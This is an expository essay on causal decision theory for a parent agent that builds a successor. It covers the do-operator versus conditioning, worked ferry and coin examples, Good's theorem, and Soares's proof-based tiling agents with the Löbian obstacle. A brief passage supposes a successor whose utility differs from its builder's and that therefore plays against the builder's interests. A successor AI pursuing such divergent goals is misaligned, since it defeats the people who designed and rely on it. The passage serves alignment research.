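# Intervening on a successor agent's decision node in a causal Bayes net

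## A parent agent, its successor and the causal model that links them

A parent agent can predict the consequences of building a successor by intervening on the successor's decision node. The parent has a causal model of the world that includes the successor's future action as a variable. It sets that variable to some value, overriding the variable's usual causes, and calculates what would follow. Researchers developed this method for questions such as the effect of a drug or a tax, where the variable being set is usually not an agent's decision. A program that writes or rewrites other programs also needs to predict the effects of a change, but people who study such programs disagree about whether this method is the right way to do it.

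A ferry company uses a program to set its timetable. Tonight the program must hand the decision of whether the first boat sails tomorrow to a second program, which will start up at dawn and read the harbour barometer. Nobody has that reading yet, but the first program controls the code that the second will run. The first program is the parent and the second is its successor. The successor can also be the parent's later self, if the parent rewrites its own code tonight and restarts at dawn, when it will have data that it now lacks.

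### Causal Bayes nets

To compare one piece of code with another, the parent needs a model that predicts the effects of actions. A causal Bayes net is such a model, and it consists of a graph and a set of rules. The nodes of the graph are variables, an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly causes, and no path along the arrows ever leads back to where it began. Each variable has one rule, which gives the probability of each of its values given the values of its direct causes. (Textbooks call these direct causes the variable's "parents", which has nothing to do with the parent agent.) Multiplying the rules together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

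P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ)

This is the net's factorisation, with one factor per variable. Gutmann's (2025) University of Edinburgh lecture slides, *Actions and their Effects*, treat each factor as a stable mechanism that someone could change without changing the others. The direction of the arrows therefore matters. Gutmann draws three graphs over the same three variables that imply the same independencies but describe different mechanisms, so a table of correlations would not distinguish them. We need the graph to know which rule an intervention changes because, as Hammond, Everitt and colleagues point out in an introduction to causal models for AI safety, the joint distribution alone does not determine this.

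### Seeing and setting

A causal Bayes net for a storm and a barometer has an arrow from the storm to the barometer, because an approaching storm lowers the air pressure and makes the needle drop. The net has two factors, P(storm) and P(needle | storm). Suppose storms come on 20% of days, and the needle reads low before 90% of storms and on 10% of calm days.

Someone who sees a low needle conditions on it, which means keeping only the cases that fit the observation and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Gutmann compares this to filtering. The needle is low with a storm coming on 18% of all days and low with no storm coming on 8%, so it is low on 26% of days, and P(storm | low) is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

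If someone opens the barometer's case and pushes the needle down, the needle's position no longer depends on the weather. Computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator represents this by deleting only the rule that linked the needle to the weather and fixing the needle at "low". P(storm | do(low)) therefore equals P(storm), the 20% chance of a storm on any day.

For a net of any size, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the operation as the original product with one factor missing:

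P(all other variables | do(xⱼ := b)) = the product of P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ) over every i except j

The intervention replaces xⱼ with b wherever xⱼ is a cause of another variable. On the graph, it removes the arrows into xⱼ and keeps the arrows from xⱼ to other variables.

Observing a variable and setting it sometimes give the same probabilities. Nothing in this net causes the storm, so P(low | do(storm)) equals P(low | storm), which is 90%. But the two operations differ in when they are defined. Conditioning divides by the probability of what was observed, so it is undefined when that probability is zero. The do-operator can set a variable even to a value that its ordinary rule would never produce.

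For someone who is choosing what to do, Pearl thinks that only the do-operator gives the right number. In *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021), Pearl writes the expected utility of an option x as

EU(x) = Σ Pₓ(y) U(y)

where U(y) is the utility of outcome y and Pₓ(y) is the probability that y would come about if one were to do x. He then lists what goes wrong if the conditional probability P(y | x) takes the place of Pₓ(y). Patients would stay away from the doctor to make serious illness less likely, and people would tamper with barometers to ward off storms.

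Unlike a barometer reading, the key variable in the ferry case is a decision. Gutmann also has an example involving a decision, from 1986 hospital data on two operations for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Surgeons mostly gave open surgery to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, so learning that a patient had open surgery makes a large stone more likely. If we delete the rule by which the surgeons chose, the success rates become 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the other procedure, which reverses the ranking. The do-operator here sets a choice that surgeons made in response to something they could see, and a successor's action is the same kind of variable.

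### The graph for a parent and its successor

The ferry needs seven variables. A hidden state S, whether a storm is coming, causes the successor's observation O', which is the barometer reading at dawn. The observation causes the successor's belief B', its estimate of how likely a storm is. The belief and the installed program together cause the successor's action A', to sail or to stay in port. The action and the hidden state together cause the utility U, which measures how well the day goes by the parent's standards. Finally the parent's own action A, which it takes tonight, causes the program. Writing π' for the program, the factorisation is

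P(S) · P(A) · P(π' | A) · P(O' | S) · P(B' | O') · P(A' | B', π') · P(U | S, A')

The storm affects U directly, because it endangers a boat at sea, and also through the barometer, the belief and the decision.

π' also stands for the successor's decision rule, or policy, which is the function from observations to actions that its program carries out. An example is "Sail unless the needle reads low." For simplicity, the step from reading to belief is fixed in the graph, and the parent chooses only what the successor does with its belief. If the parent could also change how the successor forms beliefs, the graph would need another arrow, from π' to B'.

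The skeleton of this graph comes from Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, a technical report on when an agent can prove that building a successor much like itself is a good idea. For Soares, an agent in a causal graph is a node whose effect on its output nodes is some function of its input nodes. A parent at node A can construct a successor if its action can turn another node, A', into an agent in the same sense. Soares has no separate nodes for the successor's belief and program. The program comes in through a condition on A' instead:

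P[A' = π'(O') | O = o, do(A := a)] = 1

O is the parent's observation. For the ferry, this is whatever information the timetable program has tonight, which the seven-variable graph takes as given. If the parent has observed o and takes action a, the successor's node is certain to do whatever π' prescribes for the observation O'. Soares then relaxes this condition, because in most realistic settings cosmic rays, unexpected failures or other agents trying to control the same node might prevent it from following π'.

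Giving the program its own node has a precedent in the work of Hammond and colleagues. They treat an agent's policy as the rule for its decision variable, and once the policy is fixed, their diagram of the agent becomes an ordinary causal Bayes net. They also add mechanism nodes, which let them distinguish interventions that an agent can take into account when it chooses its policy from those that come too late for that. The ferry example has the same two stages, since the parent chooses the program tonight and the program determines the sailing tomorrow.

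### A choice and an event

A' is an odd variable to set because the successor and the parent see it differently. At dawn the successor has a barometer reading and compares what would happen if it sailed with what would happen if it stayed. For the successor, A' is open, and its own deliberation will settle it. For the parent, tonight, A' is an event that will happen tomorrow, caused like any other event, in this case by the barometer reading and a piece of code. If the parent knew the reading and had chosen the code, it could predict the sailing much as it predicts the needle from the storm.

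Everitt and colleagues find the same two views in a single agent. An agent that is part of the world it acts on can view its actions both as outputs that it selects and as consequences of facts about its environment. For example, looking at cat pictures can be a way to procrastinate and also evidence of bad air in the room. In their simplest graph, a hidden state influences both the action and what the agent goes on to perceive, so the action carries information about the state whether or not the agent wants to use it. With a parent and a successor, the two views belong to two agents, or to one agent before and after a rewrite. The link from bad air to cat pictures is also accidental, whereas the link from the storm to the sailing decision is there by design, since the decision is left to the successor because it has access to the barometer.

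In *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl draws the same graph of a medical treatment twice, once to show a "compelled act", which he glosses as an explained reaction, and once to show a "free act", which he glosses as a decision. A doctor who hears that a colleague prescribed a drug is dealing with an explained reaction and may infer something about the patient from it, but the colleague may not do so while still deciding. Pearl advises in verse that "Whatever evidence an act might provide / On motives that cause such acts" should play no part in deciding whether to choose that same act. He treats free will as a software illusion and doesn't claim that the decider is outside the causal order. One of the questions he raises is what computational use the illusion has. In *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects* (2013), Pearl gives a practical reason for representing actions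 separately from observations. He holds that the main role of causal models is to evaluate new actions and policies that nobody had in mind when building the model.

The long dispute between evidential and causal decision theory may come down partly to which of the two drawings applies. Evidential decision theory has an agent treat the action it is considering as evidence about the world, while causal decision theory has it consider only what the action would bring about. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* discusses a suggestion by Meek and Glymour that the two camps don't really disagree about rational choice. They suggest that everyone should compute expected utilities from conditional probabilities, and that the camps disagree about whether the act counts as an intervention. This is already hard to settle for one's own act. Pearl's verse is addressed to someone deciding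 on "that same act", but the parent is deciding on a program, which will produce the act later in response to a reading the parent won't have when it decides.

### Three questions about one boat

Suppose the parent wonders, "What happens if the successor sails?" This could mean any of the following. In each reading, the parent sets its own action, do(A = a), because it chooses tonight which program to install.

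- What if the parent forces the successor to sail? The boat leaves whatever the barometer reads and whatever the program would have done about it. In symbols, this is E[U | do(A = a), do(A' = sail)], where E[U | …] is the expected utility.
- What if the parent learns that the successor chose to sail? Here the program ran as usual, and the parent imagines reading in tomorrow's log that the boat left. This is E[U | do(A = a), A' = sail].
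- What if the parent builds the successor and lets it choose? This is E[U | do(A = a)], with nothing further about A'.

The last expression doesn't specify a single action for the successor. It refers to the whole decision rule, under which the successor sails on some mornings and stays in port on others, with each action weighted by how often the barometer reading would lead to it. In the chapter on actions and plans, Pearl calls instructions of this form, "do x if you see z", conditional actions, and he treats them as an extension of the simpler intervention that sets a variable to a constant.

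## What is cut when the successor's action is set from outside

If the parent wants to know what would follow from forcing the successor to sail, do(A' = sail) deletes one factor from the ferry's factorisation. The factor is P(A' | B', π'), the rule that turns the successor's belief and program into a decision. What remains is

P(S) · P(A) · P(π' | A) · P(O' | S) · P(B' | O') · P(U | S, A' = sail)

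The ferry graph has seven arrows, and the deletion removes two of them, the arrow from the belief B' to A' and the arrow from the program π' to A'. (The parent also sets its own action A, but no arrows lead into A in this graph, so that cuts nothing.)

The other five arrows work as before. A storm still lowers the needle, and the successor still reads it. The needle still reads low on 26% of mornings, and on those mornings the successor believes that a storm has a 69% chance of coming. If its program is "Sail unless the needle reads low", the program prescribes staying in port. The boat leaves anyway, because the belief and the program no longer have any connection to the action. (Whether a model can sensibly contain such mornings is a separate dispute.)

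Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, notes that an intervention can affect only the descendants of the variable it sets. The only descendant of A' is the utility U, so the storm, the barometer reading and the belief keep their earlier probabilities. The chance of a storm stays at 20%, since forcing the successor to sail gives no evidence about the weather. If the parent instead read in tomorrow's log that the successor had chosen to sail, the chance would fall to about 3%, because the needle can't have read low, and only 2 of every 74 mornings without a low needle have a storm coming.

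The intervention leaves the causal links downstream of A' intact, so a boat that the parent forces out into a storm fares just as badly as one that the successor chose to send.

The parent computes expected utility by summing over the variables it doesn't know. The observation, the belief and the program drop out of the sum because they can't influence U once A' is fixed. That leaves the first formula below, and the second is its counterpart for conditioning. Both sum over the hidden states s.

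E[U | do(a')] = Σ P(s) E[U | s, a']

E[U | a'] = Σ P(s | a') E[U | s, a']

Everitt and colleagues give the same pair of formulas for a single agent choosing its own action, and there too the only difference is the weight on the hidden state. The term E[U | s, a'] is the same in both, since once we know the state and the action, it doesn't matter how the action came about. By Bayes' rule, the weight in the second formula is

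P(s | a') = P(s) P(a' | s) / P(a')

The term P(a' | s) represents the successor's judgement by giving how often it takes the action in each state. The first formula doesn't include this term, so it gives the same answer whether the successor's judgement is good or bad.

### A successor that sees the coin

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup. The successor can take a risky action, which pays 50 on heads and 10 on tails, or a safe action, which pays 20 either way. The successor can look under the cup before choosing, but the parent can't. The successor wants the same payouts as the parent, so it takes the risky action on heads and the safe one on tails.

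If the parent forces the risky action, the coin is still fair, and the expected payout is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30. Forcing the safe action is worth 20. If the parent learns that the successor chose the risky action, the coin must have landed heads, and the payout is 50. If the parent builds the successor and lets it choose, the payout is 50 when the coin lands heads and 20 when it lands tails, so the expected payout is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 35.

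The risky action has the same payoffs in the first two cases, but the probability of heads is 0.5 when the parent forces the action and 1 when the parent learns that the successor chose it. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl explains the do-operator for a medical treatment as the result of giving the treatment to everyone in a population. In a thousand rounds of the coin game, forcing the risky action makes all thousand successors take it, including the 500 or so who looked under the cup and saw tails. Conditioning on the risky action keeps only the 500 or so who saw heads.

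### A signal that is right 80% of the time

Real successors can rarely observe the relevant state directly. Suppose this one can't see the coin but gets a signal, "heads" or "tails", which is right 80% of the time whichever way the coin landed. After a heads signal, the risky action has an expected payout of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42, so the successor takes it. After a tails signal, its expected payout is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, which is less than the 20 from the safe action, so the successor takes the safe action.

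Forcing the risky action is still worth 30, because the coin's odds haven't changed. Learning that the successor chose it is now worth 42, because the choice reveals the signal but no longer shows for certain how the coin landed. Building the successor and letting it choose is worth 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 20 = 31.

The parent can also ask about the risky action while supposing that a particular signal arrived:

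| Expected payout of the risky action | No signal specified | Heads signal | Tails signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening | 30 | 42 | 18 |
| Conditioning | 42 | 42 | undefined |

The last entry is undefined because this successor never takes the risky action after a tails signal, which leaves nothing to condition on.

Everitt and colleagues address the same problem by requiring the agent's model to always leave some uncertainty about its actions. An agent whose model gave an action zero probability couldn't condition on that action, and so couldn't deliberate about it. They acknowledge that this requirement fits poorly with their assumption that the agent's actual policy is deterministic. A parent could do something similar by allowing for faults. If a hardware fault unrelated to the coin reverses the successor's choice 1% of the time, the risky action sometimes follows a tails signal,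 and conditioning on both gives 18, the same as intervening. Conditioning on the action without specifying the signal gives 41.76 instead of 42. Any positive probability of the risky action after tails therefore fills the gap in the table, but including the fault in the model still needs to be justified. This doesn't settle whether the gap matters for the coherence of the intervention.

The table also gives another route to the value of building the successor. Pearl points out that we can evaluate a policy by intervening on the action separately for each value of the observation. Soares expands the parent's expected utility in this way:

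E[U | do(A = a)] = Σ P(o') E[U | O' = o', do(A' = π'(o'))]

The sum runs over the successor's possible observations, and P(o') is the probability of each once the parent has acted. For the coin, the sum is 0.5 × 42 for the heads signal plus 0.5 × 20 for the tails signal, which is 31 again. Intervening therefore doesn't have to discard the successor's information. The intervention in the first column of the table discards it because the parent sets the same action for every signal.

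### When intervening and conditioning agree

In the table, the two methods agree after a heads signal and disagree when nobody specifies the signal. The reason is a path in the graph that runs from the action to the payout against the arrows at first:

A' ← B' ← O' ← S → U

This is a back-door path, meaning a path between the action and the outcome that has an arrow pointing into the action. Pearl explains that back-door paths carry spurious associations, while paths that follow the arrows from the action to the outcome carry causal ones. Here the coin determines the payout and also, through the signal and the belief, the choice, so someone who sees the choice learns about the coin.

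Pearl states the condition under which this stops being a problem. A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door condition for an action and an outcome if

- no variable in Z is a descendant of the action, and
- Z blocks every path between the action and the outcome that contains an arrow into the action.

In the coin game, the parent could block the path by conditioning on any one of the coin, the signal or the belief. For instance, once the parent supposes a heads signal, the successor's choice gives no further evidence about the coin. Conditioning on the payout wouldn't block the path, because the payout is a descendant of the action.

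The arrow from the program to the action creates no back-door path here, because the program affects the payout only through the action. A rival who could read the program and change the payouts in response would create one.

*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) puts the rule in a form that suits a parent and a successor. Setting a variable and observing it give the same result whenever no back-door paths remain, given the actions already set and the observations already made. The action already set is the parent's own, and the observation is O', so

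E[U | do(A = a), do(A' = a'), O' = o'] = E[U | do(A = a), A' = a', O' = o']

provided that the successor has a positive chance of taking a' after observing o'.

The observation has to cover everything that affects both the successor's choice and the outcome. Suppose the parent and the successor both receive the 80% signal, but the successor has also looked under the cup. Given a heads signal, the risky action is still worth 42 if the parent forces it, but 50 if the parent learns that the successor chose it, because the choice now reveals what was under the cup. A parent that conditions only on the information it shares with the successor therefore leaves a back-door path open. Conditioning on the successor's belief and program, if the parent could do so, would be enough to block it, since Pearl shows that a variable's direct causes are always sufficient in a model without hidden common causes,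 however complicated the rest of the graph.

Another way to draw the distinction is to add a switch to the graph. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) uses such switches, called intervention variables, which are either idle or set to a value. While the switch on A' is idle, the successor's belief and program determine the action. When someone sets it to "risky", the successor takes the risky action whatever it believes. Conditioning then means assuming that the successor took the risky action while the switch was idle, and intervening means setting the switch. The back-door condition holds if the outcome is independent of the switch's position given Z and the action.

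When the condition holds, the parent can also recover the value of forcing an action without knowing the signal. It averages the conditional figures over the signal, using the signal's ordinary probabilities:

E[U | do(a')] = Σ P(o') E[U | a', o']

For the risky action this should be 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 18 = 30. But a parent with only a log of the successor's past games couldn't complete the sum. The log would contain many risky actions after heads signals but none after tails signals, so the 18 would be missing. Pearl accordingly defines a causal effect as identifiable when we can compute it from any positive distribution, one that gives every combination of observed values some chance of occurring. The parent in the example can supply the 18 only because it knows the payouts and the signal's accuracy.

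### What free information is worth

Letting the successor choose is worth 35 if it sees the coin and 31 if it gets the signal, while the parent can expect at most 30 from fixing an action in advance. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, restates the proof and traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

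Good's theorem concerns one agent before and after an observation. It carries over to a parent and a successor if the successor has the parent's utility function, starts from the same probabilities, updates them correctly on what it sees and then takes the best action. In the notation used here,

max over a' of Σ P(o') E[U | do(a'), o'] ≤ Σ P(o') × [max over a' of E[U | do(a'), o']]

The left side is the value of the best forced action, and the right side is the value of the informed successor. The proof is simple arithmetic, which the 80% signal illustrates. Each signal arrives half the time, so the table below weights each expected payout by one half.

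| | Heads signal | Tails signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Safe | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A parent that forces an action must take a whole row, and the better row is worth 30. The successor can take the best entry in each column, which gives 21 + 10 = 31. Picking column by column can't do worse than picking a row, because the successor can choose the same row in every column.

If the signal were right only 70% of the time, the risky action would be worth 22 after a tails signal, which still beats 20. The successor would then take the risky action whatever the signal, so forcing the action, learning it and letting the successor choose would all be worth 30. The signal raises the successor's expected utility only when it is right more than 75% of the time. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) say that an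 agent has an incentive to observe a variable when a link from that variable to its decision strictly raises the best expected utility it can reach. By that definition, the successor has an incentive to observe the 80% signal, which is worth 1 to it, but not the 70% signal.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's theorem to an agent that revises its beliefs on uncertain information, so the successor doesn't have to become certain of anything. This version might suit a successor with an imprecise sensor. But the theorem still requires a lot of the agent that chooses later. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* lists some of the assumptions: the later self has to update by conditioning and maximise expected utility, its basic desires have to stay the same, and the answer it learns mustn't affect the utility of each action in a given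 state.

Assuming that desires stay the same is natural for a person who looks out of the window before deciding whether to take an umbrella, but it is a substantial assumption for a parent writing another agent's code. Suppose that the successor also collects a commission of 35, which the parent doesn't care about, whenever it plays safe. Even on heads, the safe action now gives the successor 55 and the risky one 50, so it always plays safe. The parent gets 20, which is 10 less than if it had forced the risky action. The successor has perfect beliefs and maximises expected utility, but it maximises its own utility, whereas the right side of Good's inequality takes the maximum of the parent's utility in each column. A successor that wanted the payout to be as low as possible would do more damage the better it could see the coin. If it saw the coin perfectly, it could pick the worse action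 every time, for an average payout of 15.

The successor's mistaken beliefs break its link to the inequality in the same place. If the signal is right 80% of the time but the successor thinks it is right 70% of the time, the successor takes the risky action whichever signal it sees, and the parent gets 30 instead of 31.

A parent that relies on Good's result assumes that the signal affects the payout only through the action. This holds in the coin game, but it can fail elsewhere even when the agent is flawless. In one of the blog post's counterexamples, someone about to choose between a crime novel and a biography prefers not to learn who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel. In another, a predictor fills two boxes according to whether it expects the agent to look out of the window. An agent that doesn't look can expect $1, while one that looks can expect only $0.50.

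### Which number to use

A parent deciding whether to hard-wire the risky action should use 30 as the expected payout. Hard-wiring is a real act in which the parent installs a program that takes the risky action whatever it observes. In the coin game, this has the same expected payout as do(A' = risky), because the program affects the payout only through the action.

Suppose the parent has a log of games in which the successor could see the coin. Every risky action in the log paid 50 and every safe one paid 20, but this doesn't mean the successor should take the risky action more often. The risky actions paid so well because the successor avoided them on tails. If the parent hard-wired the risky action, it would get 30 on average, less than the 35 it would get by letting the successor see the coin and choose.

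The opposite mistake is to use 30 after the successor has made its choice. Suppose the successor has looked under the cup and announced that it will take the risky action. The parent still can't see the coin, but it can cancel the choice and take a sure 40 instead. If it values the risky action at 30, it will cancel. But the announcement means the coin landed heads, so the parent has given up 50 for 40. Even with the 80% signal, it would lose 2 on average by cancelling. The parent has ignored the successor's judgement, because 30 is what the risky action would be worth if the successor had taken it without looking.

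A parent deciding whether to build the successor needs the 35, which includes the 10 points the successor gains over choosing at random by taking the risky action on heads and the safe one on tails. Averaging the forced values of 30 and 20, on the grounds that the successor will take each action half the time, gives only 25. That is the value of a successor that never looks under the cup and tosses its own coin to decide. A parent using that figure would reject the successor and hard-wire the risky action, which is worth 30.

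## The case for intervening on the successor's action

In the coin game, the parent could calculate the successor's value because it knew which action the successor would take after each signal. A parent that builds something cleverer than itself usually can't know this. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why with the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves, although they could still be confident that it would win.

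Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that an agent should be able to trust a successor it builds without predicting the successor's exact actions. The principle comes from their work on tiling, in which an agent approves the construction of successors built on the same principles as itself. Yudkowsky announced a draft of that work in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). The parent may prove things about every observation the successor could make and whatever it would do in response, but the proof must not depend on working out any particular response.

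One reader of the Arbital page objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's code by hand and get every move. That would take far too long to be useful, and a parent also doesn't yet have the observation on which the successor's code will run.

The best argument for intervening on A' is that Soares used the method to prove something useful about a successor while respecting this principle.

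### Agents that act only on a proof

Soares takes his agents from *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014). Such an agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation, and a suggester, an intelligent component that nobody fully trusts, which looks for something better. The suggester proposes an action with a formal proof that it has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action.

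Writing f for the fallback policy, o for what the agent has observed and a for the proposed action, the statement that the suggester has to prove is

(1) E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))]

Soares calls this the target theorem. Both sides set the agent's own action, as Pearl recommends for anyone deciding what to do. If everything the agent can prove is true, the agent never does worse than its fallback, however bad the suggester is. A cautious designer could make the fallback "do nothing", which Fallenstein and Soares regard as at least unlikely to destroy the world, and rely on the suggester for any improvement.

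The proposed action can be to install a program in another agent. Suppose the parent's fallback in the coin game is to install a program that always plays safe, which is worth 20. Its suggester proposes installing a second suggester-verifier agent instead. This successor will receive the signal that is right 80% of the time, and its fallback is also to play safe. The parent needs a proof that installing the successor is worth at least 20.

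### What the parent has to establish about the successor

Everything from here on happens after the parent has observed o and taken the action a that installs the program, so Soares writes Eₒₐ and Pₒₐ for expectations and probabilities given O = o and do(A := a). The parent proves theorems in a theory T (a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference), and the successor proves them in a theory T'. The successor's policy is π' and its fallback policy is f'.

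The parent first has to show that the successor really is an agent of this kind. Whenever π' responds to an observation o' with an action a', either a' is the fallback action f'(o'), or T' proves that

(2) Eₒₐ[U | O' = o', do(A' := a')] ≥ Eₒₐ[U | O' = o', do(A' := f'(o'))]

In the coin game, after a heads signal, the risky action is worth 42 and the safe one 20, so the successor's suggester can look for a proof that the risky action is at least as good. After a tails signal, the risky action is worth only 18, so if T' proves only truths, no such proof exists and the successor plays safe. The parent can establish the guarantee without working any of this out, by reading the successor's code and seeing that it never departs from the fallback without checking a proof. The successor's code may differ from the parent's as long as this guarantee holds.

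The successor's fallback must also be good enough:

(3) Eₒₐ[U | do(A' := f'(O'))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))]

If the successor always used its fallback, it would do at least as well as the parent would by using its own. In the coin game, both would get 20.

The parent also needs to know that the program will run. This is the condition from Soares's definition of a successor:

(5) Pₒₐ[A' = π'(O')] = 1

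It fails if the successor's suggester can see something that O' leaves out, such as the coin itself.

### Trusting the successor's proofs

The guarantee says only that the successor has a proof in T' that its action is at least as good as its fallback. To conclude that the action really is at least as good, the parent has to prove in T that T' can be trusted. For every statement φ about a number n, T must prove that

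(4) if T' proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true

The successor has finitely many possible observations and actions, so the parent can number the observation-action pairs and treat "this action is at least as good as the fallback after this observation" as such a statement.

The successor can't simply use the parent's own theory, so that T' = T. If φ is "0 = 1", the condition is that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength can't prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. A parent that could prove (4) about its own theory would therefore prove that every possible action of the successor is at least as good as the fallback, including the risky action after a tails signal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

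Fallenstein and Soares show with an informal example that too much trust in a successor can cause trouble even without formal proofs. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed eventually, so waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent limited to the standard axioms of set theory can't complete this argument, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle blocks the bad reasoning along with the good, so any way around it must also avoid the paradox.

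The simplest way around it is to give each successor a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares start with the standard axioms as T₀ and build a series in which each theory adds an axiom that the previous one can be trusted. A parent using T₇ can then approve a successor using T₆, but only seven such rewrites are possible before reaching T₀. They find a 2013 result by Fallenstein more promising. It gives an infinite sequence of theories in which each can trust the next, but only for statements of a restricted form. If the environment is computable, "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" has this form for every t.

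They still describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists further attempts up to May 2025. But this problem doesn't count for or against intervening on A', because condition (4) doesn't use the do-operator, and a parent that calculated its utilities by conditioning would have the same difficulty trusting its successor's proofs.

### From the conditions to the target theorem

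Suppose the parent can prove all four conditions, using a weaker theory for the successor if necessary. Soares starts the derivation with what the parent wants to evaluate, which is the expected utility of installing the program and letting it run:

(6) Eₒₐ[U] = Eₒₐ[U | do(A' := π'(O'))]

The right side replaces the successor's actual behaviour with an intervention that sets A' to the action the policy prescribes for the observation. As in the coin game, this equals the sum, over all possible observations, of the observation's probability times the value of the prescribed action after that observation.

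The parent now takes one observation o' at a time. If π'(o') is the fallback action, it is as good as the fallback because it is the same action. If it is some other action, T' proves that this action is at least as good, by the guarantee (2). Steps (7) and (8) apply the trust condition (4) to that particular inequality, and the parent can conclude that the inequality is true. So for every observation,

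(9) Eₒₐ[U | O' = o', do(A' := π'(o'))] ≥ Eₒₐ[U | O' = o', do(A' := f'(o'))]

Step (10) multiplies both sides by the probability of the observation and adds up the results. Step (11) writes the two sums compactly:

(11) Eₒₐ[U | do(A' := π'(O'))] ≥ Eₒₐ[U | do(A' := f'(O'))]

By the fallback condition (3), the right side is at least what the parent would get from its own fallback, and this gives

(12) Eₒₐ[U | do(A' := π'(O'))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))]

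Finally, step (6) lets the parent replace the left side with Eₒₐ[U], the value of installing the program. This gives the target theorem, and the parent's verifier accepts the installation.

In the coin game, the parent learns that the successor is worth at least 20. If the successor's suggester finds the proof for the heads signal, the successor is worth 31, but the parent never calculates this figure or finds out that the successor plays risky after heads. It has proved only that, after either signal, the successor will do at least as well as it would by playing safe.

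### Replacing the successor's behaviour with a copy of itself

Step (6) doesn't set A' to a constant, so it differs from the intervention in the coin game that may make it look suspicious. In that game, forcing the risky action gave 30 and letting the successor choose gave 31.

This intervention is one of Pearl's conditional actions, in which the value depends on what the agent observes. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) gives the example of a tutoring programme that students join voluntarily, depending on how motivated they are. The school considers making tutoring compulsory for students with low grades and closing it to everyone else. In the graph, this change removes the arrow from motivation to tutoring and adds one from earlier grades. The same operation on the ferry's successor would remove the arrows into A' from the belief and the program, and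 add one from the barometer reading.

The tutoring rule would change the results because it would change which students get tutoring, whereas the new rule in step (6) prescribes what the successor was going to do anyway. By condition (5), A' = π'(O') with probability 1 once the parent has installed the program. The ordinary factor for A' must therefore give probability 1 to π'(O') and 0 to every other action, for any combination of causes of A' that can occur. The intervention replaces this factor with one that gives the same probabilities in these cases, so the product of all the factors stays the same.

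The old and new factors might differ for combinations of causes that have zero probability. These combinations contribute nothing to the expected utility, and the intervention can't make them possible because changing A' doesn't affect its causes.

### Why the weights on the observations survive

The sum after step (6) weights each observation by Pₒₐ(o'), its probability before the intervention on A'. Strictly, the weight should be its probability after the intervention. Lecture slides from Linköping University derive the same sum for any conditional action do(X = g(z)) and explain why the two probabilities are equal. The agent observes z before it acts, so z can't be a descendant of X, and intervening on X doesn't change the probability of a variable that isn't its descendant.

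The parent's own action, by contrast, can affect the observation because it comes first. If the installation also gave the successor a better barometer, the readings would have different probabilities than under the parent's fallback. The weights account for this because Pₒₐ includes do(A := a).

Setting the action separately for each observation also means that the successor's choice still carries information about what it observed. Suppose the intervention is do(A' := π'(O')), where π' is the policy "risky after heads, safe after tails". Someone who learns that the successor took the risky action can then conclude that the signal was heads. Correa and Bareinboim note that learning a variable's value adds nothing after an intervention that fixes it at a constant, but can change the probabilities after other kinds of intervention.

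Soares's proof therefore avoids the mistake of evaluating an informed successor as if it had no information. The parent compares 42 with 20 after heads and 20 with 20 after tails before averaging, so the proof never uses the figure of 30 for forcing the risky action. A forced value can enter through the fallback condition. For example, if f' always plays safe, the left side of (3) is E[U | do(A' = safe)]. That value is correct here because a fallback that ignores the signal is the same as a hard-wired action.

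### What the parent gains by using do

Without do, the guarantee (2) would often be undefined. After a heads signal, the successor takes the risky action with certainty, and the guarantee compares this with playing safe. Playing safe is then an off-policy action, so its conditional expected utility, Eₒₐ[U | O' = heads, A' = safe], is undefined. With do, the expected utility is 20, since playing safe yields 20 whatever the coin shows. Conditioning on the action would cause the same problem whenever the successor departed from its fallback, so the parent could complete the comparison only when the successor had found no improvement.

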